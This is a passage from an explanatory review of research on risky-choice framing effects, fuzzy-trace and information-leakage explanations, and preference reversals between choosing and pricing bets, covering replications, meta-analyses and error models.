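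In Gaines's data, the framing effect was larger among people more affected by the pandemic, which doesn't support the explanation that people think harder about a decision that feels real and so are not swayed by the wording. Among the 134 respondents who said that a friend, relative or colleague had died of COVID-19, 66% chose the certain option under the gain wording and 46% under the loss wording. Among the 353 who said that they knew nobody who had died, 54% chose it under the gain wording and 48% under the loss wording. The gap was also larger among people who were losing sleep over the pandemic than among those who weren't. These groups are too small to settle the question.

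Gaines's question also differed from the original. Its wording, "200 of those 600 people", makes it easy to see that 400 will die, a change Gaines admits he made by accident. He doubts that this explains the failure, because his results differed most from the original under the loss wording, which he hadn't changed in this way. Gaines also compares his result with 11 estimates from similar experiments that other researchers ran in 2020. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate. Naming COVID-19 instead of leaving the disease unnamed seemed to make little difference. The effect probably survived the pandemic, and something about Gaines's question that nobody has yet identified probably weakened it.

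### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

Mandel objects that people who read the numbers as minimums have a good reason to choose the certain programme under the gain wording and reject it under the loss wording. He tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the certain programme when it was described as saving 200 people, and 26% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. Each group had only about 38 people, so the margin of error on that 16-point reduction is about 30 points either way, and the word could have removed the whole effect or none of it.

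Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson reran the experiment with about 98 people per group. They reported in *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, that they found a strong framing effect despite the added word ($p < 0.001$). Mandel had put more weight on a rating of how strongly people preferred one programme, and his result for that measure did not replicate either. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn was already using "exactly" in a yearly classroom demonstration. In his two most recent classes, with 250 students in total, 63% chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die.

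This makes it very unlikely that the "at least" reading explains the whole effect, though it may explain part of it. Mandel published a reply on his website, and his 2014 finding that only people who read the numbers as minimums showed the effect still needs an explanation. But that finding compares people by how they happened to read the question, and those who read "200" as a minimum may differ from the rest in other ways. Simmons and Nelson's test is cleaner because they decided who saw the word "exactly".

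Another possible explanation for the framing effect is that the certain programme is only partly described, since it mentions the people saved or the people who die but never both. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment that tested this explanation, using 1,697 people who closely matched the US population. Incomplete descriptions accounted for some of the effect, but it persisted among the 477 people who chose between fully described options. The earlier experiment had found the same with only 97 people in that condition.

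### Where the effect shrinks or vanishes

In the 2018 reanalysis, the average effect ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on features of the task. Part of this variation comes from the probabilities used. Suppose the gamble had only a 5% chance of saving all 600 people and the certain programme saved 30. Using the 1992 estimates, the gamble is worth 37 and the certain programme 20 under the gain wording. Under the loss wording, the gamble is a 95% chance that everyone dies, worth −532, and the certain programme is 570 certain deaths, worth −599. The gamble has the higher value under both wordings. If the chance of saving everyone is 95% instead, the certain programme has the higher value under both. Prospect theory therefore implies that the wording should reverse choices at middling probabilities but not at extreme ones.

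*Probabilities and the risky-choice framing effect* (DeKay and Garge, 2023) reports evidence for such an inverted-U pattern. Kühberger reads the evidence as less favourable to the theory. Its 1992 version predicts that people will take risks for improbable gains and avoid them for improbable losses, but his 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal of the usual pattern. Comparing improbable gains with improbable losses is not a clean test of rewording, because a small chance that everyone is saved, when reworded as a loss, becomes a large chance that everyone dies.

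Time pressure seems to strengthen the framing effect in some studies and weaken it in others. In *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, Wyszynski and Diederich (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which 43 students each made hundreds of choices between disease programmes, with either one or three seconds to decide. The students gambled about 40% of the time under the gain wording and 60% under the loss wording, and the gap was more than twice as large with one second as with three. Svenson and Benson had found in 1993 that a 40-second limit made the effect smaller, and Igou and Bless reported something similar in 2007 for 35 seconds compared with 95. It may be misleading to call all of these limits "time pressure", because 35 seconds is enough time to think about the numbers and one second is barely enough to take them in.

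Few people will volunteer to lose their own money, so experimenters who want to test real stakes give participants money first. In the gain version, a participant might choose between a sure $2 and a one-third chance of $6. In the loss version, she gets $6 and chooses between losing $4 for certain and a two-thirds chance of losing all of it. In 2002, Kühberger and colleagues compared real and hypothetical payoffs of two sizes and found the usual framing effect only for the larger amounts. With small amounts, people gambled because so little was at stake. The best-known version of the disease problem will always be hypothetical, because no experiment can put real lives at stake.

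The experiment with lives, money, animals and crops showed that the domain matters less than one might expect, and the type of framing matters more. Public-health campaigns can stress either the benefits of a screening test or the dangers of skipping it. Meta-analyses of such messages find very small effects on persuasion, around $d = 0.10$ in some cases, and often none. A review of 24 randomised trials on cancer found that messages about losses somewhat increased detection behaviour in the short run but didn't change attitudes or intentions. Labelling a single feature, such as "80% lean" meat, does change how people rate a product. In a meta-analysis on food, positive labels had a large effect on attitudes ($d = 0.82$) but almost none on what people intended to do ($d = 0.05$). Replications of the disease problem therefore don't show that rewording changes people's choices in general.

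### Whether individuals reverse

A framing effect can switch a group's majority from one option to the other, as it did in 1981, or just change the majority's size. Kühberger gives the example of an experiment with 30 people per wording in which 10 choose the sure gain and 3 choose the sure loss. The difference is statistically significant, but most people gamble under both wordings. Both kinds of effect violate description invariance, but in this example prospect theory's stronger prediction, that people avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses, fails for gains. In the 1999 meta-analysis, the majority did switch, from 63% choosing the certain option for gains to 59% choosing the gamble for losses, but the shift was much smaller than in the original study.

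Neither kind of result shows that most individuals reverse their choices. Kühberger writes that about three-quarters of the participants in 1981 "showed the effect", but each of them answered only once. Some of the 72% who chose to save 200 people might also have chosen the certain programme under the loss wording, and nobody can tell how many. A gap of 28 points would arise if 28 people in every hundred changed their answer with the wording and the rest answered the same way under both.

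Researchers have had little success in predicting who is susceptible to framing. Kühberger finds no consistent relationship with thinking style and only weak ones with age and skill with numbers. An earlier study had suggested that people with more working memory show a larger effect, which would be strange if framing were a lapse of attention. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect*, a registered report (the journal approved its plan before data collection), tested 425 North Americans and found no such relationship on the disease problem. Wyszynski and Diederich did find a larger effect among students who enjoyed taking risks, who gambled in 45% of gain trials and 71% of loss trials, compared with 36% and 53% for those who enjoyed it least. Every group showed the effect on average, but some students may not have been affected by the wording at all.

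## Gist and implied information as explanations of framing

Prospect theory explains people's choices in the disease problem through calculations with 200, 400 and 600. Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd applied to framing in 1991, explains the same choices almost without numbers. On their account, a person who reads a problem stores in parallel both a verbatim record of its exact words and numbers and a record of its gist, or rough meaning, such as "some people will live". Adults can use either record, but they prefer to base their decision on the simplest gist that distinguishes the options.

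*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes categorical gist as the simplest level, which only distinguishes some from none or good from bad, while ordinal gist distinguishes more from less. People use more precise levels only when the simpler ones don't decide the choice. Someone choosing between a job with paid holiday and an otherwise identical job without any needs only the distinction between some and none. If both jobs offer paid holiday, she has to consider which offers more.

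The theory derives the choice under the gain wording in three steps:

1. The reader simplifies the options. The certain programme becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or no one will be saved".
2. She ignores what the options share. Both may save some people, so the difference is between saving some and saving no one.
3. She applies a value from long-term memory, that saving lives is good, and chooses the certain programme.

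Under the loss wording, the certain programme becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or nobody will die". Only the gamble includes the possibility that nobody dies, so the same value favours it.

The gist explanation does not depend on the numbers 200 and one-third, so it implies that the framing effect should persist when vague words replace them. In Reyna and Brainerd's research, the effect got larger. Prospect theory cannot be used to calculate a value for "some people" without a number, although readers could supply a guess.

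### Deleting half of the gamble

The gamble in the disease problem has two parts, a chance of saving everyone and a chance of saving no one. In prospect theory, saving no one has a value of zero, so deleting the words "and a two-thirds probability that no people will be saved" should make no difference. Fuzzy-trace theory implies that deleting them should remove the framing effect, because both options then have the gist "some people will be saved". Under both theories, deleting the other part instead, so that the gamble mentions only the chance of saving no one, should make the effect larger.

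Anton Kühberger and Carmen Tanner tested these predictions in 2010 with 558 people, mostly from the United States and Germany. Each person read four stories, about contaminated water, genetically engineered crops, a fish disease and an endangered forest. In the fish story, 12 species were at risk. The certain option would save 4 of them, and the gamble had a one-third chance of saving all 12. Each person saw only one wording and one version of the gamble. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China, after registering their plan in advance. The table shows how often people chose the gamble:

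| What the gamble mentioned | 2010, gain wording | 2010, loss wording | 2021, gain wording | 2021, loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Only the half where all are saved (or all die) | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the half where none are saved (or none die) | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

The results of both studies match fuzzy-trace theory. In the Chinese sample, the gap in the middle row was about 4 points in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points. That rules out a gap close to the 21 points found for the complete gamble.

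Zhou and colleagues then varied the numbers in the water story. With 892 people, they set the chance of saving everyone at 25%, 47% or 72%, and the deletion removed the effect each time. With another 906 people, they varied how good the gamble was by setting the number of sick children at 32, 40 or 48. One treatment would certainly save the health of 10 children, and the other had a 25% chance of saving the health of every sick child.

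This last experiment also tests prospect theory. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, saving 10 children for certain has a subjective value of 7.6, while the gamble has a value of 6.1 with 32 sick children, 7.5 with 40 and 8.8 with 48. Under prospect theory, people should therefore switch to the gamble as the number of children rises. But 44%, 49% and 50% chose it when they read the complete gamble under the gain wording, and the number of children had no significant effect across all the conditions. This result fits fuzzy-trace theory, because "some or none" describes all three gambles equally well. However, each person answered all three versions, and some may have repeated their first answer. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that people may be less likely to calculate when they answer several problems in a row.

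### Rival readings of the deletion results

Even so, Zhou and colleagues think it would be unwise to reject prospect theory on this evidence, because the theory doesn't specify what people do with information that a problem leaves out. The shortened gambles aren't equivalent to the complete one. For example, "There is a one-third probability that all 12 species will survive" omits what happens otherwise.

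If readers assume that a few species would survive otherwise, the gamble looks better under the gain wording than it did when the text ruled this out. Under the loss wording, a two-thirds probability that all 12 will die leaves open that some will die in the remaining third, so the gamble looks worse. Both changes shrink the framing effect, and the choices in both studies moved in these directions. The same assumption predicts the larger effect in the bottom row, where a reader told only about the chance that none will survive might expect some, but not all, to survive otherwise. Prospect theory could therefore explain the whole table if people assume "some" where the text leaves an outcome unstated. The dispute over whether "200" means "at least 200" raised a similar problem.

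Another way to rescue prospect theory is to drop its assumption that an outcome of zero has no value, an assumption Kühberger considers unrealistic. If people see saving nobody as worse than neutral, leaving that outcome out of the gamble's description makes the gamble more attractive. The revised theory would be hard to distinguish from fuzzy-trace theory, which also explains the choice by the possibility of saving nobody.

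Kühberger stresses that the certain option is incompletely described in the usual problem, and suggests that emotion may explain the rest of the effect. "200 people will be saved" is good news and "400 people will die" is bad news, while the complete gamble is a mixture. Deleting the part of the gamble in which no one is saved leaves only good news, so the contrast with "200 people will be saved" disappears, whereas deleting the other part leaves only bad news and increases the contrast. This explanation predicts the same pattern as fuzzy-trace theory without relying on a comparison of "some" with "none".

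He and Gradl found some support for this in 2013. When people evaluated each option on its own, the wording changed their opinion of the certain option but had little effect on their opinion of the gamble. In fuzzy-trace theory, the preference comes from comparing the options, so the theory doesn't obviously predict a changed opinion of only one. But the emotional explanation also implies that the framing effect should vanish when the certain option mentions both the people saved and the people lost. Some studies found that it did, but it persisted in DeKay's larger experiment with complete descriptions.

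A more general objection to fuzzy-trace theory is that researchers have a lot of freedom in deciding what the gist is. The gamble might save all 600 people, and "all" is as simple as "none", yet the derivation replaces it with "some". Readers who kept "all" would be comparing "some saved" with "all saved or none saved", and valuing lives wouldn't give them a reason to prefer either option. Zhou and colleagues considered one alternative, an ordinal gist that compares saving fewer people for certain with a lower chance of saving more. It gives no clear preference, so it doesn't explain the framing effect, and it doesn't address why "all" becomes "some".

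Gist alone also can't explain the exceptions. The theory predicts a clear preference for the certain option under the gain wording, but 44% of the Chinese participants chose the gamble. A 95% chance of saving everyone has the same categorical gist as a 5% chance, so the framing effect should be equally large for both, but DeKay and Garge found that it was smaller at extreme probabilities. The deletion experiments only covered chances between 25% and 72%, where gist may be enough to explain the effect.

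The most likely explanation is that people use both gist and numbers. Kühberger describes a 2023 study by Huizenga and colleagues, who turned four theories of framing into precise models and tested them against one another. Most participants fitted a hybrid model that combined ideas from several theories.

### Children and intelligence agents

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that framing effects in problems like these grow as people grow up and gain experience, whereas they should shrink if they came from poor arithmetic or careless reading. Corbin, Reyna and colleagues (2015) argue in *How Reasoning, Judgment, and Decision Making are Colored by Gist-based Intuition* that people rely more on gist as they gain experience and expertise, so many biases increase with development.

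Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, gave framing problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The younger children showed no framing effect because they responded to differences in quantity between the outcomes, which don't change with the wording. It would be odd to conclude from this that they were more rational than adults or had firmer preferences.

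The same idea led Reyna, Chick and colleagues to study intelligence agents, who make risky decisions for a living. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2013), they gave 30 problems with gain and loss wordings to agents, college students and adults who had finished college. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. This is strong evidence that professional experience doesn't remove the effect, but weaker evidence that experience causes it, because intelligence agencies select and train their staff, so agents may differ from students in many other ways.

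The evidence on age is also more mixed than the theory suggests. *The combined role of task, child's age and individual differences* emphasises that developmental trends differ between framing tasks. Among adults, Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 18 studies with more than 3,000 participants, in which younger people took somewhat more risks than older people under gain wordings but not under loss wordings. This would make the framing effect larger in older adults, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts, but the age difference was small and appeared mainly in certain kinds of problem.

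Reyna and Brainerd (2011), in *Dual Processes in Decision Making and Developmental Neuroscience*, say their theory predicts both improvements and reversals with age. As they get older, children should get better at tasks that need an exact answer and become more biased on tasks where adults rely on gist. Because the theory can predict either result, it is testable only if researchers classify the task before they see the data. For the disease problem, they had good reason to expect a reversal, because Reyna and Brainerd had explained the adult effect by gist three years before the study with children.

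### What a choice of words gives away

A different explanation, information leakage, is that people respond to a description's wording because they can infer something extra from it. "Half full" and "half empty" are true of the same glasses, but people don't use them interchangeably. In a 2003 study by Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, 88% of people described a four-ounce cup containing two ounces as half full if it had previously been empty. If it had been full, they tended to call it half empty.

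Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, explain framing with a reference point, the level the speaker started from or expected. Speakers tend to mention the property that has risen above its reference point, and listeners pick up on this. In one of their experiments, participants had a full cup and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Those who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started out full. The same happened with quarters and three-quarters, and questionnaires showed that participants hadn't guessed the experiment's purpose.

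Sher and McKenzie used dice to measure more precisely how speakers choose a frame. Some participants rolled a die with one black side and five white ones, and others rolled a die with five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted some dice towards the rarer colour and others towards the more common one. Three black results in six rolls are more than people would expect from the first die and fewer than they would expect from the second. When participants got this result, 83% of those whose die had one black side described it as "black three out of six times", compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

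A listener can use this pattern to work out which die the speaker had. Let $C$ be the possibility that the die has one black side, and $a$ the event that the speaker mentions black. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(C \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(a \mid C)\,P(C) + P(a \mid \text{not-}C)\,P(\text{not-}C)}$$

If the listener initially thinks the two dice are equally likely, hearing "black three out of six times" raises the probability of a single black side to $0.83/(0.83 + 0.36)$, or about 70%. Hearing "white three out of six times" lowers it to $0.17/(0.17 + 0.64)$, or about 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but a sensible listener should draw different conclusions from them.

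Sher and McKenzie conclude that the usual version of description invariance is too strong. On their view, two descriptions have to lead to the same decision only if they give the listener the same relevant information. A participant in a framing experiment who is told that 80% of patients survive also learns that the speaker chose to mention survival. A patient who doesn't know how dangerous operations usually are has some reason to worry more about "20% mortality" than about "80% survival", because people tend to mention mortality when it is unusually high.

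Wording can also reveal an opinion. In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or incompetent but had the same proportion of successful projects in both cases. They were much more likely to report the brilliant team's success rate than the incompetent team's, so a listener who hears about successes has some reason to think well of the team.

This is a good explanation of why "80% lean" beef gets higher ratings than "20% fat" beef. It also fits a recent finding, cited by Kühberger, that the effect shrinks or disappears when people can try the product. Once they know what the beef tastes like, they have less need to infer anything from the label. The experiments on speakers and listeners show that people could reasonably respond to the wording, but they don't show that this is why people do. In the lung-cancer study, the framing effect was no smaller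 among physicians than among patients, even though physicians presumably knew more about normal survival rates and so had less to learn from the wording.

### Does the disease problem leak information?

According to Sher and McKenzie, nobody yet knows whether implied information explains the framing effect in the disease problem. The problem states that 600 people are expected to die and that the estimates are exact, so "200 will be saved" gives the reader little new information about the expected outcome. The wording could still suggest which programme the writer prefers.

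To test this, they gave participants complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then asked them to describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member initially thought the speaker equally likely to prefer either programme, hearing "200 will be saved" should raise the probability that the speaker preferred the certain one to about 63%, while hearing "400 will die" should lower it to about 27%.

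These are fairly large changes, but they explain the framing effect only if people treat an experimenter's questionnaire as advice and follow it. The participants also tended to describe the gamble as a chance that 600 would be saved and a chance that 600 would die, regardless of their preference. In the original problem, both halves of the gamble mention the same kind of outcome as the certain programme, so it isn't clear what readers should infer from the whole description.

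In a separate experiment, Sher and McKenzie told participants which programme to promote. Participants more often chose the "saved" wording for both programmes when they were promoting the certain one. They seemed to know which wording would be more persuasive, but not necessarily whether people would treat it as evidence or simply like how it sounded.

### Steady values and unsteady choices

Both explanations suggest that someone can have a steady attitude and still give different answers to reworded questions. In a case of information leakage, a patient who wants to live may reasonably take "20% mortality" as a sign of danger. If she changes her answer because she inferred more risk from the wording, the change is not evidence that she lacks a preference.

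The argument is harder to make for gist, because the reader doesn't learn anything new about the outcomes. She values lives under both wordings but applies that value to "some saved or none saved" in one case and "some die or none die" in the other. The deletion experiments give this account some support, since her choice depends on which outcomes the text mentions. The rival explanation, based on good and bad news, is compatible with it unless she is merely reacting to pleasant words, because "Four species will survive" is good news only to someone who wants the fish to survive.

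But the attitude this supports is very general. Believing that saving lives is good doesn't determine whether to prefer a one-third chance of saving 600 people or a certainty of saving 200. So a person who switches programmes when the wording changes may care about the victims but have no settled preference between the programmes. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Choice in Context*, point out that someone whose ranking of the options is incomplete can choose differently in different contexts without making a mistake. The phone customer who keeps whichever of two tariffs is the default may likewise have no settled preference between them.

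If a researcher can invent a new gist for every reversal, no reversal could count as evidence against someone having an attitude. The explanation therefore needs evidence beyond the choices it is meant to explain, such as a prediction about what will happen when half of the gamble is left out, or, for a language model, evidence about its internal representations. It would be hard to say that someone valued lives at all if they also switched between preferring 200 and preferring 400 people saved for certain, with no other difference between the programmes.

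Neither explanation covers every kind of rewording. Changing an option's label from "Case 1" to "(A)" doesn't alter the option's gist, and it doesn't normally reveal anything about the speaker's expectations or opinions, so a choice that depended on the label would need a different explanation.

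## Preference reversals between choice and pricing

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the option they rejected. The descriptions stay the same and only the question changes, so a reversal violates procedure invariance, not description invariance. It also provides more evidence about individuals than the disease problem does, because each person both chooses and sets prices.

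### One pair of bets

Most experiments pair a P bet, which has a high chance of a modest prize, with a $ bet, which has a low chance of a large one. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* (Kim, Seligman and Kable, 2012) used P bets such as an 84% chance of $20 and $ bets such as a 24% chance of $70. Both of these bets pay $16.80 on average, so a cautious person can reasonably prefer the P bet, and someone who likes risk can reasonably prefer the $ bet.

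Suppose that Anna chooses the P bet. When asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $15 for the P bet and $25 for the $ bet. If her prices are truthful, she is indifferent between each bet and its price, which has an awkward consequence:

1. The $ bet is as good to her as $25.
2. $25 is better than $15.
3. $15 is as good to her as the P bet.

If her preferences are also transitive, meaning that preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C, she must prefer the $ bet to the P bet. But she chose the P bet. Unless she misstated a price or her preferences are not transitive, which bet she prefers depends on whether the experimenter asks her to choose between the bets or to price them.

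### Getting people to state truthful prices

Sellers often ask for more than they would accept, so Anna might just be bargaining. Most experimenters prevent this with a scheme that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. Anna owns a bet and states her price. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, she plays it.

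Her price therefore affects whether she sells but not how much she gets. If the bet is worth $17 to her and she asks for $25, an offer of $20 leaves her with a $17 bet when she could have had $20. If she asks for $12, an offer of $14 means she has to sell a $17 bet for $14. She can't do better than to ask for exactly $17.

Economists later pointed out that this argument assumes, as expected utility theory does, that people evaluate a bet the same way when it is part of a larger lottery. Someone who violates that assumption could understand the scheme and still state a misleading price. Other experimenters therefore used different payment schemes, and the reversals still appeared.

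### Students, gamblers and sceptical economists

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments in which people chose between a P bet, with a high chance of a small win, and a $ bet, with a low chance of a larger win. They later priced each bet separately. Some participants named selling prices and others buying prices, and some actually played the bets while others received an hourly wage. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students gave the $ bet a higher price every time they had chosen the P bet.

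Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972; published in a journal in 1973). A professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks, using a computer display and a roulette wheel. Players bought 250 chips with their own money, chose one bet from each of 20 pairs, and then priced all 40 bets under the random-offer scheme. In one pair, the P bet had a 10 in 12 chance of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3, while the $ bet had a 3 in 12 chance of winning 91 chips and otherwise lost 21. Both bets were worth 7 chips on average.

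The dealer recorded 53 complete games by 44 people, seven of whom were dealers. Among the pairs of favourable bets, players chose the P bet 229 times and then put a higher price on the $ bet in 185 of those cases, or 81%. They chose the $ bet 255 times and put a higher price on the P bet in 25 of those cases, or 10%. The first kind of reversal is now called standard and the second is called opposite. Of the 33 players who could have shown both kinds, 28 had a higher rate of standard reversals.

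Half of the pairs were unfavourable bets, which players could pay the dealer to avoid. These were mirror images of the favourable ones, so the $ bet carried a small chance of a large loss. These pairs helped test whether players named high prices just because they enjoyed gambling and wanted to keep their bets. If so, players should have overpriced the $ bet here too. Instead, players who chose the $ bet gave the P bet the higher price 76% of the time, which usually meant offering more to avoid the $ bet they had chosen.

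This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the analysis left out the 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs in which one price was negative and the other was positive or zero. In 134 of these, players demanded money for the $ bet and offered money to get rid of the P bet, which is the reverse of the expected order. The stakes were also modest. Players could have used $5 chips, but nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents, and the average loss was $2.36.

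In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect had no relevance to economics. They listed possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, changes in wealth during the experiment, and participants' suspicion that the experimenters, who were psychologists, might be deceiving them. They then designed their own experiments to rule these out. Reversals occurred in 56% of the cases where participants chose a P bet without real incentives, and in 70% with them. When participants chose a $ bet, reversals in the opposite direction occurred in only 11% and 13% of cases, respectively.

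### Circular preferences or wrong prices?

Anna's answers could come from circular preferences or from prices that don't match her choices. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tried to distinguish these possibilities in 1990 by adding a sure sum of money. They used only reversals in which the sure sum fell between the two prices. For Anna, who priced the bets at $15 and $25, it could be $18. She then chooses between $18 and each bet, and there are four possible results:

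| Sure sum or $ bet? | Sure sum or P bet? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ bet | Sure sum | Circular preferences | 10% |
| Sure sum | Sure sum | $ bet overpriced | 66% |
| $ bet | P bet | P bet underpriced | 6% |
| Sure sum | P bet | Both bets mispriced | 18% |

In the top row, Anna prefers the $ bet to $18, $18 to the P bet, and the P bet to the $ bet, so her choices are circular even if her prices are ignored. In the next row, she takes $18 instead of a bet she had demanded $25 for, so her price was too high.

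The payment scheme in this study also avoided the objection to random offers. Participants sometimes played whichever bet they had priced higher, so only the order of their prices mattered. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, object that this gave people no reason to get the amounts right, even though the diagnosis depends on them.

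Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, raise two further problems. The method discards every reversal in which the sure sum doesn't fall between the two prices, which was almost half of them. It also can't detect an overpriced P bet. Suppose Anna prices the P bet at $15 and the $ bet at $25, but her choices between bets and sure sums imply that they are worth $13 and $14 to her. Offered the two bets, she picks the P bet. She would take $18 over either bet, so the method would attribute the reversal only to her overpricing of the $ bet. It would also miss that her choices are circular, which would show up only with a sure sum between $13 and $14.

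Loomes and Pogrebna avoided these problems by asking for many more choices. In their second experiment, 184 people chose repeatedly between each bet and sums from £4 to £11. This let them estimate a bet's value as the sum at which a person would take the bet half the time. The same people also stated a value for each bet four times, on a slider that started at zero, with no mention of buying or selling.

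| Bet | Average payout | Value inferred from choices | Value stated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet: 80% chance of £12 | £9.60 | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| $ bet: 25% chance of £50 | £12.50 | £6.55 | £18.32 |

People priced both bets higher than their choices implied, but the gap was far larger for the $ bet. This confirms the main conclusion from 1990 and makes it unlikely that underpricing of the P bet contributes much to reversals. Loomes and Pogrebna take no position on whether choices or prices reveal a person's true preference, though it is hard to defend an average price of £18.32 for a bet that pays £12.50 on average.

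### Why prizes matter more in prices

Lichtenstein and Slovic's original explanation was anchoring. To price a bet, a person starts from the prize and adjusts downwards for the chance of not winning it, but doesn't adjust far enough. Starting from $70 leaves more room for error than starting from $20. In a choice between two bets there is no natural starting point, so the prize doesn't dominate. (An anchor can also be a number that has nothing to do with the option.)

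A more general explanation, scale compatibility, is that people give more weight to information expressed in the same units as their answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so prizes count for more in pricing than in choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that a used-car buyer making a counter-offer may, for the same reason, give too much weight to the asking price and too little to the car's condition.

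Tversky and his colleagues expressed the change in weight with a simple formula, which Kim and colleagues also use. A bet with probability *p* of winning an amount *a* gets the score

$$U(p, a) = \log p + \alpha \log a$$

where α is the weight on the amount. If two bets have the same average payout, the P bet scores higher whenever α is below 1 and the $ bet scores higher whenever α is above 1. A reversal therefore doesn't require a large change in weight. Someone whose α is 0.95 when choosing and 1.05 when pricing would reverse on every such pair.

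Eye movements fit this account. Kim and colleagues tracked 24 people as they made 100 choices and priced 100 bets. People looked more at probabilities when choosing and more at amounts when pricing. Earlier experiments had found a similar difference when people uncovered information by moving a mouse, but moving a mouse takes effort and may itself change how people gather information.

These results don't establish that looking at the prize causes the higher price, since people may look longer at the number they have already decided to use. Kim and colleagues put the amount above the probability for half of the participants and below it for the other half. The top number drew 77% of first glances and more attention overall, but the order had no significant effect on choices, prices or reversals. With only 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

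The better test is to change the units. In 1990 Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced money with prizes such as a pass to local cinemas, and reversals became much less common, as scale compatibility predicts. Anchoring on the prize is harder here because a cinema pass doesn't give people a number to start from. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, kept the money prizes but changed the units of the answer. In one condition, their 60 participants priced bets in dollars as usual. In another, they received cash and stated the lowest chance of winning a prize that they would accept in exchange for it. When they later chose between bets, reversals occurred in 48% of the comparisons with dollar prices and 27% of those with probabilities.

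People's answers agreed better with their choices when they answered in probabilities rather than dollars, but they did not reason better. Collins and James included two questions with an obviously correct answer, such as the value of a guaranteed $12. Ignoring errors of one cent or one percentage point, 30% of participants got both wrong when answering in probabilities, compared with 17% when answering in dollars.

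### Can random error explain the asymmetry?

When Kim and colleagues repeated each pair of bets, participants picked the same bet about 79% of the time. Some preference reversals must therefore be accidents, but accidents alone should not favour one direction so heavily.

Suppose that a share *q* of real preferences favour the P bet. People make the wrong choice with probability *r* and put the prices in the wrong order with probability *s*, and the two errors are independent. The share of standard reversals minus the share of opposite ones is then

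$$(2q - 1)(s - r)$$

Under this model, standard and opposite reversals should be equally common if both tasks are equally error-prone. In the casino, 38% of the pairs of favourable bets produced a standard reversal and 5% an opposite one, a difference of 33 points. Players chose the P bet almost half the time but priced the $ bet higher in 86% of pairs. Assuming that people are right more often than wrong, the model fits these results only if at least 86% of real preferences favoured the $ bet and players chose the wrong bet at least 46% of the time. Repeated choices would then agree only about half the time, compared with 79% in the eye-tracking study, although that study used different bets and participants.

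In more sophisticated accounts, the error is lopsided. A sensible price for an 84% chance of $20 can't exceed $20, but a price for a 24% chance of $70 (the $ bet) can be anything up to $70. Someone who is unsure what the bets are worth can therefore overprice the $ bet by more. Pavlo Blavatskyy developed a detailed model in which random variation in choices and prices can produce reversals.

Collins and James fitted Blavatskyy's model to each participant's answers. For dollar prices, the model predicted standard reversals in 21% of comparisons and opposite ones in 20%. The actual figures were 45% and 3%. Random choice could therefore account for almost as many reversals as people made, but not for their direction. The model did better when people answered in probabilities, predicting reversals of either kind in 33% of comparisons, when the actual figure was 27%. Collins and James conclude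 that the units of the answer and random choice together explain preference reversals. This explanation is plausible, but it is still inconsistent with procedure invariance, which implies that the units shouldn't matter.

Loomes and Pogrebna tested the role of noise more directly by asking each person the same questions several times. They compared each person's most frequent choice with the middle of that person's stated values, which removes most accidental errors. This left 117 standard reversals and one opposite reversal among 184 people. When they inferred the values from choices, only 12 people showed a standard reversal and one showed an opposite reversal. So choices mostly agreed with other choices, and the reversals appeared when people had to state a value.

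Many of these reversals were extreme. Eighty-five people valued the $ bet at more than £12, the most that the P bet could pay, and still chose the P bet all eight times they were offered the pair. They could have sold the $ bet at their stated price and had more money than the P bet could give them.

People who put a high value on one $ bet also tended to put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the correlation between the stated value of a $ bet and its value inferred from choices was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that people use different mental processes to choose and to state values, and that each process is fairly consistent. A researcher who used only prices or only choices would therefore see what looks like a stable preference.

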